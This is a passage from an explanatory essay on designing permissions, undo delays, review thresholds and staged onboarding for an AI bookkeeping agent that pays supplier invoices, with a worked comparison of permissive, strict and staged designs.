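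An undo button is misleading if it can't reverse the action. Gmail's "undo send" works because Gmail waits a few seconds before sending the message. A harness could likewise hold each approved payment for half an hour and display a cancel button next to the pause control. The payments would rarely be urgent, and the delay would give the manager a chance to notice a mistake such as an extra zero in the amount.

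The maker can then widen the agent's permissions as its record grows, but a short record proves less than people expect. If an agent makes *n* payments without an error, then by a standard rule of thumb its true error rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After a month of 40 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be 7 per cent.

Under the expected-cost rule, an agent needs a longer clean record before larger payments can skip review. If a review costs 25p and catches half of the errors, skipping it makes sense for a £20 payment once the error rate is below 2.5 per cent. The agent can demonstrate that with 120 clean payments, or three months' work. For a £200 payment, the rate has to be below 0.25 per cent, which takes 1,200 clean payments, or two and a half years. A maker could shorten the wait by combining records from many customers, if their invoices are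 similar enough.

The record also can't be based on the manager's own approvals. If she misses half of the errors, those will count as clean payments. Suppliers' statements are a better source, because a supplier soon complains about money that never arrived. Permissions should also shrink again when conditions change, such as when Hill Roofing appears to have a "new" bank account, because a hundred good payments to the old account are no evidence that the first payment to the new one is safe.

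### The first ten minutes

Here is how the bookkeeping agent might behave in its first ten minutes under three designs. All the numbers are illustrative. The company has £60,000 in its account and twelve unpaid invoices in its inbox, one of them a forgery for £4,200.

Under the permissive design, the manager grants the agent full access to the company's email and bank account on a single screen. The agent reads the twelve invoices and, in the third minute, reports that it has paid them all. She is delighted and has no reason yet to suspect the forgery.

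With the strict design, she spends two minutes on separate permission screens for email and the bank, then four minutes answering eight questions about limits, approvers and categories. The system then asks for her approval to open each invoice and to match each one with a purchase order. At ten seconds a prompt, these approvals last until the tenth minute, and she still hasn't seen a draft. She will have clicked "yes" at least 24 times before she reaches the prompts that matter, the ones for releasing the payments.

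The staged design starts with a sample company and shows a finished payment list within a minute. She then gives the agent read-only access to the inbox. In the fourth minute, the agent shows her own twelve invoices on one page, with the forgery at the top because its bank details differ from those on earlier invoices. She sets it aside and looks through the rest. In the eighth minute, she connects the bank, which lets the agent prepare payments but not release them. The harness caps the first day's total at £500. She approves one payment of £180 to a supplier she knows and watches it go out, with a pause button beside it.

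| After ten minutes | Permissive | Strict | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result from the company's own invoices | 3 minutes | Just over 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Permission screens, questions and approvals | 1 | 34 | 3 |
| Payments made | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Most money the company could have lost | £60,000 | £0 | £500 |

On these numbers, the staged design delays the manager's first result by one minute and removes more than 99 per cent of the possible loss. The strict design is the safest for the first ten minutes, but she may then stop using it. If she continues, she could approve the forged invoice out of habit.

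The staged design resolves only some of the conflict. Twelve paid invoices are more impressive than one payment and a list, so a customer who tries both products on the same afternoon may well buy the permissive one. The staged design also keeps asking her about larger payments for as long as she uses it. Its worst-case loss counts only money and leaves out the harm from a leaked inbox. The design also costs the maker more to build and depends on a bank that offers separate permissions for preparing and releasing payments.

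Other jobs have no harmless first stage. An agent that answers a company's phones has to talk to real customers from the first call, and nobody can take back what it tells them. Its maker can test it with invented callers and start it on simple questions, but eventually it has to speak to a customer while a person listens, ready to take over the call.
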